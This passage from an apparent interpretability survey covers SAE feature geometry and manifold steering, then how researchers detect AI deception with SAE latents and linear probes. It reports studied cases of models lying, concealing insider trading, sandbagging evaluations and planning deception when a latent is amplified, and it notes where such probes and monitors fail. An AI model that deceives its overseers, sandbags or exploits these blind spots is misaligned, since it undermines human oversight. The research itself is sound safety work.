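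Olah also warned against discarding the dimensions that don't fit a circle, because what looks like noise could be part of the feature. The vectors for neighbouring points on a curve are almost parallel, which makes them hard to tell apart, so a network may bend the curve through extra dimensions to separate them.

### Curves in pieces

An SAE has no single latent for a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied what SAEs do instead. They call any curved, low-dimensional shape that activations seem to lie on a manifold, and they model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds:

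$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where $S$ is the small set of manifolds active on the input. If every manifold is a ray, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it. Otherwise the latents tile it, each covering a part. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish shattering, where the latents fire in turn, from dilution, where many overlapping latents fire together. They trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it has dimensions. On the manifold for years, some latents fired on years with a particular final digit, and others tracked the decade.

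Tiling may explain some of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds, since two SAEs can divide the same curve at different points and both describe it correctly. It is a less natural explanation for a latent that doesn't obviously belong to a continuous range, such as the one for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations.

Tiling also makes manifolds hard to find. Two latents that span a plane can be at right angles, in which case clustering by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, would separate them. Bhalla and colleagues look at which latents fire together. They record each latent as on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics:

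$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i b_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

The $b_i$ account for how often each latent fires. A large positive $c_{ij}$ means that two latents tend to fire together, and a large negative one means that they tend not to, as with the latents for Monday and Tuesday on a shattered circle. Either is a reason to group them. In a small test with three latents each for days, colours and temperature, this method separated the groups well, while cosine similarity did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method also found a manifold for the degree of measurement error in scientific text, which the researchers had not been looking for.

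As a more direct remedy, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, trained SAE variants whose latents come in blocks of, say, three. The latents in a block turn on or off together, and each one's strength can be negative. The length of a block's contribution shows how strongly the concept is present, and its position shows which version of the concept it is.

On artificial data made by adding manifolds together, these blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for a top-k SAE. The data matched the blocks' assumptions exactly, so this result only shows that the method works when those assumptions are right. In DINOv3, a real vision model, blocks used about three dimensions on average even when they could use 16. Blocks also gave shorter descriptions of the activations, partly because it takes fewer bits to specify which blocks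 are active. Specifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, compared with about 239 bits for 30 active latents out of 3,000.

The method also gives a new account of InceptionV1's curve detectors. A single block was active for curves at every orientation, whereas each neuron or ordinary latent had covered only a narrow range. On this account, the ten neurons respond to different parts of one continuous feature, and we learn little about the network's features by counting them. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, components that cycled once accounted for 59% of the block's variance, those that cycled twice for 18%, and those that cycled three times for 12%. A plain circle would have only the first kind, so the result fits Olah's warning about extra dimensions.

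### Steering along a curve

Researchers usually steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, which moves them in a straight line. If the activations lie on a circle, this line cuts through the inside of it. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and the model responds to whichever day is nearest. On a path along the circle from Monday to Thursday, a third of the length is nearest to Tuesday and another third is nearest to Wednesday. On a straight path, only 14% is nearest to each, and the midpoint is 0.22 from the centre, far from any day.

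In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted one curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each day and another through its average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less closely, at 0.89 and 0.53.

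When the researchers steered along the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs change naturally and recovered the curved path, which makes it much harder to dismiss the curve as a by-product.

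Other studies also found that steering along a straight line can take activations outside their normal region. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found this in experiments that steered models towards particular probability distributions over numbers. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the advantage of a curved path depends on how strongly the activations curve. A practical difficulty is that someone has to know the feature first. Wurgaft and colleagues used labelled examples of each day and assumed that days form a cycle. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), Oozeer, Raval and colleagues developed a method that needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed order.

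Some computations, however, use only a straight part of a curve. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a small attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence, so that 3, 8, 5 gives 3, 8, 8. The model placed the numbers 1 to 1,000 on a curve. One direction, which accounted for 70% of the variance, encoded their order, and the other directions encoded their identity.

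One experiment replaced part of the vector for a number in a sequence with the corresponding part for a larger number. When only the order part was replaced, the model often kept reporting the original number after it should have moved on to a later, larger one. This replacement transferred the larger number's order in 40% of cases and its identity in under 1%. Replacing only the identity part made the model report the new number in 92% of cases and affected the order in under 3%.

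This is a problem for the rule. Order and identity both depend on which number it is, so the two parts are strongly dependent and the curve would probably count as irreducible. Yet the model uses them for different purposes, and researchers can change one without changing the other. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't rely on interventions. A definition based on how the model uses the curve might count it as two features.

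A probe can predict a value accurately without finding the direction the model uses. In the same model, a linear probe predicted the numbers' values with an $R^2$ of 0.98, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the direction the model used to compare them.

### Rabbits as mixtures of archetypes

The archetype proposal came from a study of DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. The model divides an image into patches and represents each as a token. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues first trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on these tokens. Many of the latents' directions were more alike than they would be if the model's features were nearly at right angles. The tokens of a single image also formed smooth, low-dimensional sets, even after the researchers removed positional information.

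To explain this, they turned to the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who models concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as colour and weight. The regions are convex, so anything on a straight line between two members of a category is also a member. Each region has a prototype, and membership varies with closeness to it. Wurgaft and colleagues also draw on conceptual spaces. They adopt the idea that distance reflects similarity, but they don't require the regions to be convex.

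Fel and colleagues call their version the Minkowski representation hypothesis. The model has a large set of archetypes $a_j$, which form separate groups called tiles. Each token is a sum of contributions from a few active tiles, and each contribution is a weighted average of the archetypes in that tile:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\;\sum_{j \in T_i} w_j a_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} w_j = 1.$$

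Here $S$ is the set of active tiles and $T_i$ is the set of archetypes in tile $i$. Suppose an animal tile contains "rabbit" at $(4, 0, 0)$ and "cat" at $(0, 4, 0)$, and a depth tile contains "foreground" at $(0, 0, 2)$ and "background" at $(0, 0, -2)$. A token that is 75% rabbit and 25% cat, and 90% foreground and 10% background, is

$$(3, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1.6) = (3, 1, 1.6).$$

The averages from one tile fill a polytope (a flat-sided shape) with archetypes at its corners. Adding every point of one polytope to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, hence the name.

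An archetype is an extreme case, not necessarily a typical one. The rabbit archetype would be the most rabbit-like point in the tile, whereas Rosch's prototypes consist of properties that members of a category typically have. Psychologists have some evidence that people also remember idealised, extreme members when they learn a category by contrasting it with others.

### What supports the hypothesis

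The strongest theoretical argument for the hypothesis comes from attention. Each head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and the outputs of different heads add up, which is the structure the hypothesis describes. But the value vectors change with every image, so the argument gives each image its own polytopes and doesn't show that the model has one fixed set of archetypes. It also leaves out the MLPs.

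Fel and colleagues report three observations from DINOv2's last layer. They describe them as preliminary evidence, not proof, and each has an alternative explanation:

- Weighted averages of only ten archetypes per image reconstructed its tokens about as well as the SAE. However, fitting ten archetypes to each image gives them an advantage over an SAE that has to serve every image. The test also used a single tile, so it doesn't test whether contributions from several tiles add up.
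- The archetypes formed groups that tended to be active together, as tiles would. Ordinary correlations between the things in an image could have the same effect.
- A straight line between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it.

The third observation is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis than the researchers suggest. A Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. The line should leave the region that real tokens occupy only if the two tokens use different tiles, or if real tokens fill only part of the shape. Curved manifolds would explain the observation more simply.

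Even if the hypothesis is true, a layer's activations alone can't reveal the tiles. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, but it is also the sum of three line segments, so someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether it came from two tiles with three archetypes each or three tiles with two each. Fel and colleagues prove that such decompositions are generally not unique, and suggest looking for the missing information in attention weights and earlier layers. The rule for irreducible features can at least be used to test a proposed plane, but not to tell whether the list of such planes is complete.

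### Polytopes by design, and a warning about regions

One way around the problem is to build a network that has to use archetypes. In *The Polytopal Neural Network*, Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations at chosen layers with weighted averages of learned archetypes and passed only these averages to the next layer. Accuracy fell slightly. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a network with 128 archetypes classified 78.6% of images correctly, compared with 81.2% without the constraint. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, accuracy was 94.46% with ten archetypes and 94.47% without the constraint.

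The archetypes can be easy to interpret. With three archetypes for pictures of clothing, the images closest to the archetypes were tops, trousers and shoes. In one picture of a snake, most of the image was near an archetype for a small snake in a scene, while the head was near one for the scales of a hognose snake. Removing the archetype with the largest weight changed more predictions than removing a random one, but this is expected because it also changes the activations more.

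These networks show that archetypes are enough for good classification, but not that DINOv2 has them. Each constrained layer also uses one polytope instead of a sum of several.

Another difficulty with defining a concept as a region is that the region may also contain other things. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fitted a region to each of 1,000 visual concepts, such as an object that people had marked in photographs. Each region is a cone of directions with a minimum and maximum length, just wide enough to contain 50 example images. The regions contained about 94% of new images with the concept (their sensitivity). But when equal numbers of images with and without the concept were tested, only 50% to 55% of the images inside the region had the concept (its specificity), barely better than chance. In one vision model, the typical region contained 95% of the images with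 the concept and about 93% of the others.

Regions for particular words did better, with a specificity of 79%. The regions are large because their boundaries depend on the most extreme of the 50 examples. A polytope might fit more tightly. Still, we learn little from showing that a concept's examples lie inside a region unless other examples lie outside it.

### Telling a curve from a mixture

The two proposals give different advice to someone who wants to read or change a feature:

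| | Curve | Mixture of archetypes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a value | Find the position along the curve | Find the weight on each archetype |
| Changing a value | Move along the curve | Move towards an archetype and stop there |
| A more intense feature | A longer vector | More weight on one archetype, up to 100% |
| Halfway between distant values | Usually empty space | A valid mixture |

In the rabbit example, steering towards "rabbit" would take the token from $(3, 1, 1.6)$ to $(4, 0, 1.6)$, and going further would leave the polytope. Fel and colleagues suggest that such limits could explain why the benefits of steering with SAE latents level off or reverse when researchers steer too strongly. But steering too strongly along a straight line would also take the token off a curve, so this pattern isn't evidence for one proposal over the other.

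Intensity looks like a better test, because Olah's definition allows vectors of any length, while weights that add up to one limit the length. The cones in GPT-2 seem to be evidence for scaling. However, a tile could look like a cone if one of its archetypes represented the absence of the feature, so researchers would need to check whether the length has a limit.

The test with "very late on Monday" can't settle the matter either, because the seven days could be the archetypes of one tile. Midnight on Tuesday would then be half Tuesday and half Wednesday. On a circle of radius 1, that mixture lies 0.90 from the centre, so it is hard to distinguish from a point on the circle.

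The test is clearer for days that are further apart. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday lies 0.22 from the centre. If the model uses mixtures, it should treat this point as a normal activation and give both days some probability. Wurgaft and colleagues saw jumps along straight paths, which is evidence against mixtures, at least for days in Llama. For DINOv2, a fair test would compare only tokens that use the same tiles, such as two different mixtures of rabbit and cat, and check whether real tokens occur between them.

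Researchers could also test this without steering, by giving a language model a sentence that leaves the day open, such as "The meeting is on either Monday or Thursday, and that day is". If the activations at the end of the sentence lie well inside the circle, the model uses the interior, perhaps to represent uncertainty. If they stay on or near the circle, at one of the two days, the curve is the better description.

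## Deception: a safety category built from examples

Deception is one of the properties that safety researchers most want to detect from a model's activations. A model might behave well while its developers are testing it and differently afterwards, and a detector that reads its internal state could expose this even if its outputs looked honest. But measuring how well a detector works requires deciding which cases count as deception. Researchers can test a proposed feature for days of the week because everyone agrees which day follows Monday, but they have no such agreed answers for deception.

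### Latents for secrecy and betrayal

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The brain sciences latent came from this work. The researchers also described latents they called safety-relevant, under headings such as unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, dangerous content and deception. Those related to deception had labels such as "treacherous turns", "biding time / hiding strength" and "secrecy or discreetness".

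The dictionary was too large to read through, so the researchers searched it for topics they had in mind. They wrote prompts about a topic, noted which latents fired most strongly, and often kept only those that fired on a whole set of prompts and stayed inactive on contrasting ones. Sometimes a Claude model wrote the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. The researchers then read the examples that most strongly activated each latent and amplified the latent to see how the model's behaviour changed. They had no rule for what makes something a deception latent, so they judged by whether it looked like one.

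Many of the strongest examples are about people. The "treacherous turns" latent fired on text about a company that changes its behaviour once an acquisition is complete, and the "biding time" latent fired on text about characters who wait years for revenge. A model could use such latents just to follow a novel. Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to conclude much from the latents' existence, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. They also said that they had not shown any of these latents to be useful for safety, and that it would be more informative to study when the latents fire.

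Amplifying the secrecy latent gives somewhat stronger evidence. When the researchers set it to five times its highest activation in the texts they had collected, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. The latent can therefore cause deceptive behaviour when amplified this far beyond its observed range.

Another experiment used latents with labels other than deception. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its input. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Setting this latent to twice its highest observed activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. Amplifying a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Even here, it is unclear whether the original reply was deceptive, because Claude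 may have been playing along with the request.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that latents with deception labels failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. It attributes this either to automatic labels that describe the latents badly, which is a known risk of labelling from top examples, or to strategic deception depending on computations spread over many latents. In a second test, with 149 prompts about insider trading, some patterns in the latents did distinguish the model's responses. But the response categories were whether the model made the trade, found it without making it, or did neither, so they record rule-breaking rather than lying.

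### A probe trained on true statements

Instead of searching a dictionary, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) made their own examples of deception and trained a linear probe on them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

1. Take a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Present it as the model's reply to an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. Then do the same with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
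3. Ignore the last five tokens of the reply, so that the probe sees roughly "The blue whale is the" and can't tell whether the statement will turn out true.
4. Train a classifier to tell from the activations on the remaining tokens which instruction the model received.

The probe's score for a reply of $n$ tokens is the average

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w \cdot h_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and $w$ is the learned direction. Because the reply is identical in both versions, the difference in activations should reflect the model's intention to complete it honestly or deceptively. But it could also reflect something else about the instructions, such as which of them calls for more pretence.

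The Apollo team trained the probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it in quite different situations. In one, a simulated trading bot could conceal that it had used inside information. In another, the model could deliberately do badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on these tests. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

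This result was surprisingly good for a probe trained on statements about topics such as whales. However, the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and a follow-up study by Parrack and colleagues found that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play. Averaging over tokens may also cause errors, since a long honest passage can outweigh one short lie.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and found that its success depended heavily on the instructions. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. The researchers then wrote instructions for particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. These are some of the AUROCs:

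| Test | Standard instructions | Best instructions for a type of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Model explicitly told to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The standard probe is nearly perfect when the test resembles its training examples. On known facts it does worse than chance, usually scoring honest responses higher than deceptive ones. The figures in the right-hand column are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721.

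They also trained probes directly on part of each dataset, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations nearly always contain enough information to separate a dataset's deceptive responses from its honest ones, though some of that information may be incidental to deception. But they found no single direction that works for all ten datasets. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which type of deception worries them and choose a probe to match.

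### Detection rates and false alarms

A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of AI agents using tools under pressure. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

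Suppose a company screens 100,000 runs, 100 of which contain falsification, and the false-alarm rate is 2% per run. The probe would flag about 57 of the 100, along with about 2,000 runs without falsification, so its specificity (the share of its flags that are correct) would be under 3%. The stricter threshold would halve the false alarms but catch only 19 of the 100. There could be more false alarms in practice, because the 2% rate applies to each turn and a run can have many turns.

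The agents in the experiment were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records of what Gemini had done. The probe therefore can't have been reading Gemini's intentions directly. It presumably detected GLM's representation of falsification in a text. That may be all an auditor needs, but it is closer to a model's knowledge of lies than to what happens inside a model when it lies.

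### Why labelled cases are hard to find

All these figures assume that the test cases are labelled correctly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody yet has the correctly labelled examples needed. Smith had earlier criticised the strong feature hypothesis, and Chughtai helped develop the Apollo probe. The three researchers use a rule to define strategic deception, which is when a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. They describe three obstacles to applying this rule.

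A stick insect misleads predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player thinks the opponent believes. If someone trains a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, its behaviour is probably more like the dog's. To tell the difference, researchers have to change what the target seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

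MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a scene that described the agent's posture and expression. When asked who would be likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a role without trying to fool anyone, like an actor who says false things on stage.

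Putting a model under pressure may change what it believes. This complicates a common test for lying, in which researchers ask a question in a neutral setting, ask it again under pressure, and count a contradiction as a lie. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked in the MASK scenarios. If Gemini had really come to believe that it was Qwen, its answer was false, but it was not lying.

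Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. Researchers could label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning includes an intention to deceive, but this would miss deception that the model doesn't write down. They could train a model to hold a known belief and then lie about it, but they would still have to check that it holds the belief. Or they could look for known falsehoods and ignore intention.

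Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried something close to this last approach. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 situations and told the language model that labelled them not to infer intent. A response counted as a lie if it contradicted the available evidence or denied an ability the model clearly had. Even so, about a quarter of the original labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with all the relevant information.

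They then trained models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie included in the training, but was only between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. These detectors use transcripts rather than activations, so the result doesn't directly count against probes. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that methods using internal representations are more promising. Those methods still need labels, though. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, notes that many of the lies tested were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals, and predicts that this approach will work less well as models become more capable.

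### One denial under two definitions

Smith and colleagues' rule explains why strategic deception is dangerous, and it excludes actors and stick insects, but it refers to beliefs and intentions, which nobody can yet reliably measure in a language model. The alternative is to define deception by typical examples, such as instructed lying, role-play and concealment. Researchers can produce these in large numbers and train a probe on them, which in effect classifies new cases by their similarity to the examples. However, the probe may rely on a similarity unrelated to what makes the examples deceptive.

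The insider-trading test shows how the two definitions can conflict. The prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha, which receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If the model uses the tip anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the model may say no.

This is clearly deception if we judge by likeness to typical examples. The statement is false, the conversation shows that Alpha knows this, and the statement conceals a broken rule.

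By the rule, the denial is deception only if the model is trying to make someone believe that there was no tip. If the model treats the manager as real, it is probably trying to do that. If it treats the exchange as a story about a bot under pressure, the manager is a character, and the person who wrote the prompt already knows about the tip. The model's words could be identical in both cases. Researchers could rewrite the scene so that the manager has obviously seen the tip. A model that denies things by reflex might keep denying the tip, while one that is deceiving strategically should stop. But a model playing its part well would also stop, so this experiment can rule out a reflex but not role-play.

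As with the decoy duck, the detector's measured specificity depends on the definition chosen. Suppose a probe fires on 90 of 100 denials and 2 of 100 honest answers. If every denial counts as deception, 90 of the 92 firings are correct, a specificity of 98%. If half of the denials count as role-play instead, and the probe fires on them just as often, only 45 firings are correct and specificity falls to 49%. An AUROC of 0.96 on this test is therefore good evidence that the probe detects concealment in a story, but much weaker evidence that it would detect a model deceiving its developers.

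### Is there a common core?

The typical examples may still share something that a probe can find. *Rift* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to the activations on 48 neutral prompts, so that one probe can be used on different models. These probes transferred between model families, and between lies told in role-play and lies told in a game where the model had to make the user believe something false. A probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. Checks on whether response length explained the transfer between model families gave mixed results. The models were lying on request in both formats, so the results are evidence that instructed lies have something in common, but they don't show that a model pursuing its own aims would produce the same pattern.

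*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) addresses this gap by training probes on each kind of deception and testing them on the other. It reports that success at detecting deception can occur without success at controlling it, and vice versa. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. It compared logistic regression, which looks for the best boundary between honest and deceptive examples, with subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Logistic regression gave better directions for detecting deception, while subtraction gave better directions for causing it. For sycophancy, the pattern was reversed.

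This complicates Barez and colleagues' definition, which requires a feature to predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Both directions might meet these requirements, but neither would be the only deception feature, and the direction that best detects deception wouldn't necessarily be the best one for suppressing it.

### Checking every feature for safety

A more ambitious idea is to examine all of a model's features instead of choosing a test for deception in advance. In 2023, Olah wrote that safety requires claims such as "a model will never lie", which ordinary testing can't establish because it measures average performance on a sample of inputs. With a complete set of features, researchers might be able to make claims about everything the model could do. Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative.

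The most obvious difficulty is that a list of features may be incomplete. Templeton and colleagues thought that they might be orders of magnitude short of a full list for Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding every feature with their methods would take much more computation than training the model had. Lewis Smith's argument about tacit knowledge suggests that even unlimited computation might not be enough, because a model's deceptive behaviour could come from many mechanisms that share nothing a dictionary could list. A bacterium, for example, behaves as if it were trying to maximise its descendants, though no part of it represents that goal. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Eleni Angelou and Smith call for more attention to how intentional descriptions, such as "it is deceiving us", relate to descriptions of mechanisms. One commenter on the post suggests that an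 intention might belong to the model as a whole, in which case looking for the circuit that implements it would be a category mistake.

Probes can detect some kinds of deception from activations, so at least some of the relevant information is explicit. But even a complete list of features would not be enough. A model could use the secrecy latent to summarise a spy novel or to plan a lie, so the latent isn't safe or unsafe in itself. Features that are harmless separately could also be harmful together. For example, a model that represents what a user believes and what the user would like to hear has much of what it needs to mislead them.

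Partial lists can still help, as Smith accepts, because someone looking for examples of worrying behaviour needs only some of the relevant features to be explicit. In the forgetting experiment, for example, researchers found the conflict latent by looking at what was active just before a false statement. They hadn't predicted that it would matter, and to build a probe for deception they would have had to collect examples of this behaviour first. Researchers have a reason to investigate if such a latent activates during a safety test, but they learn much less if it doesn't, because the model might be deceiving them through a mechanism that isn't on the list.
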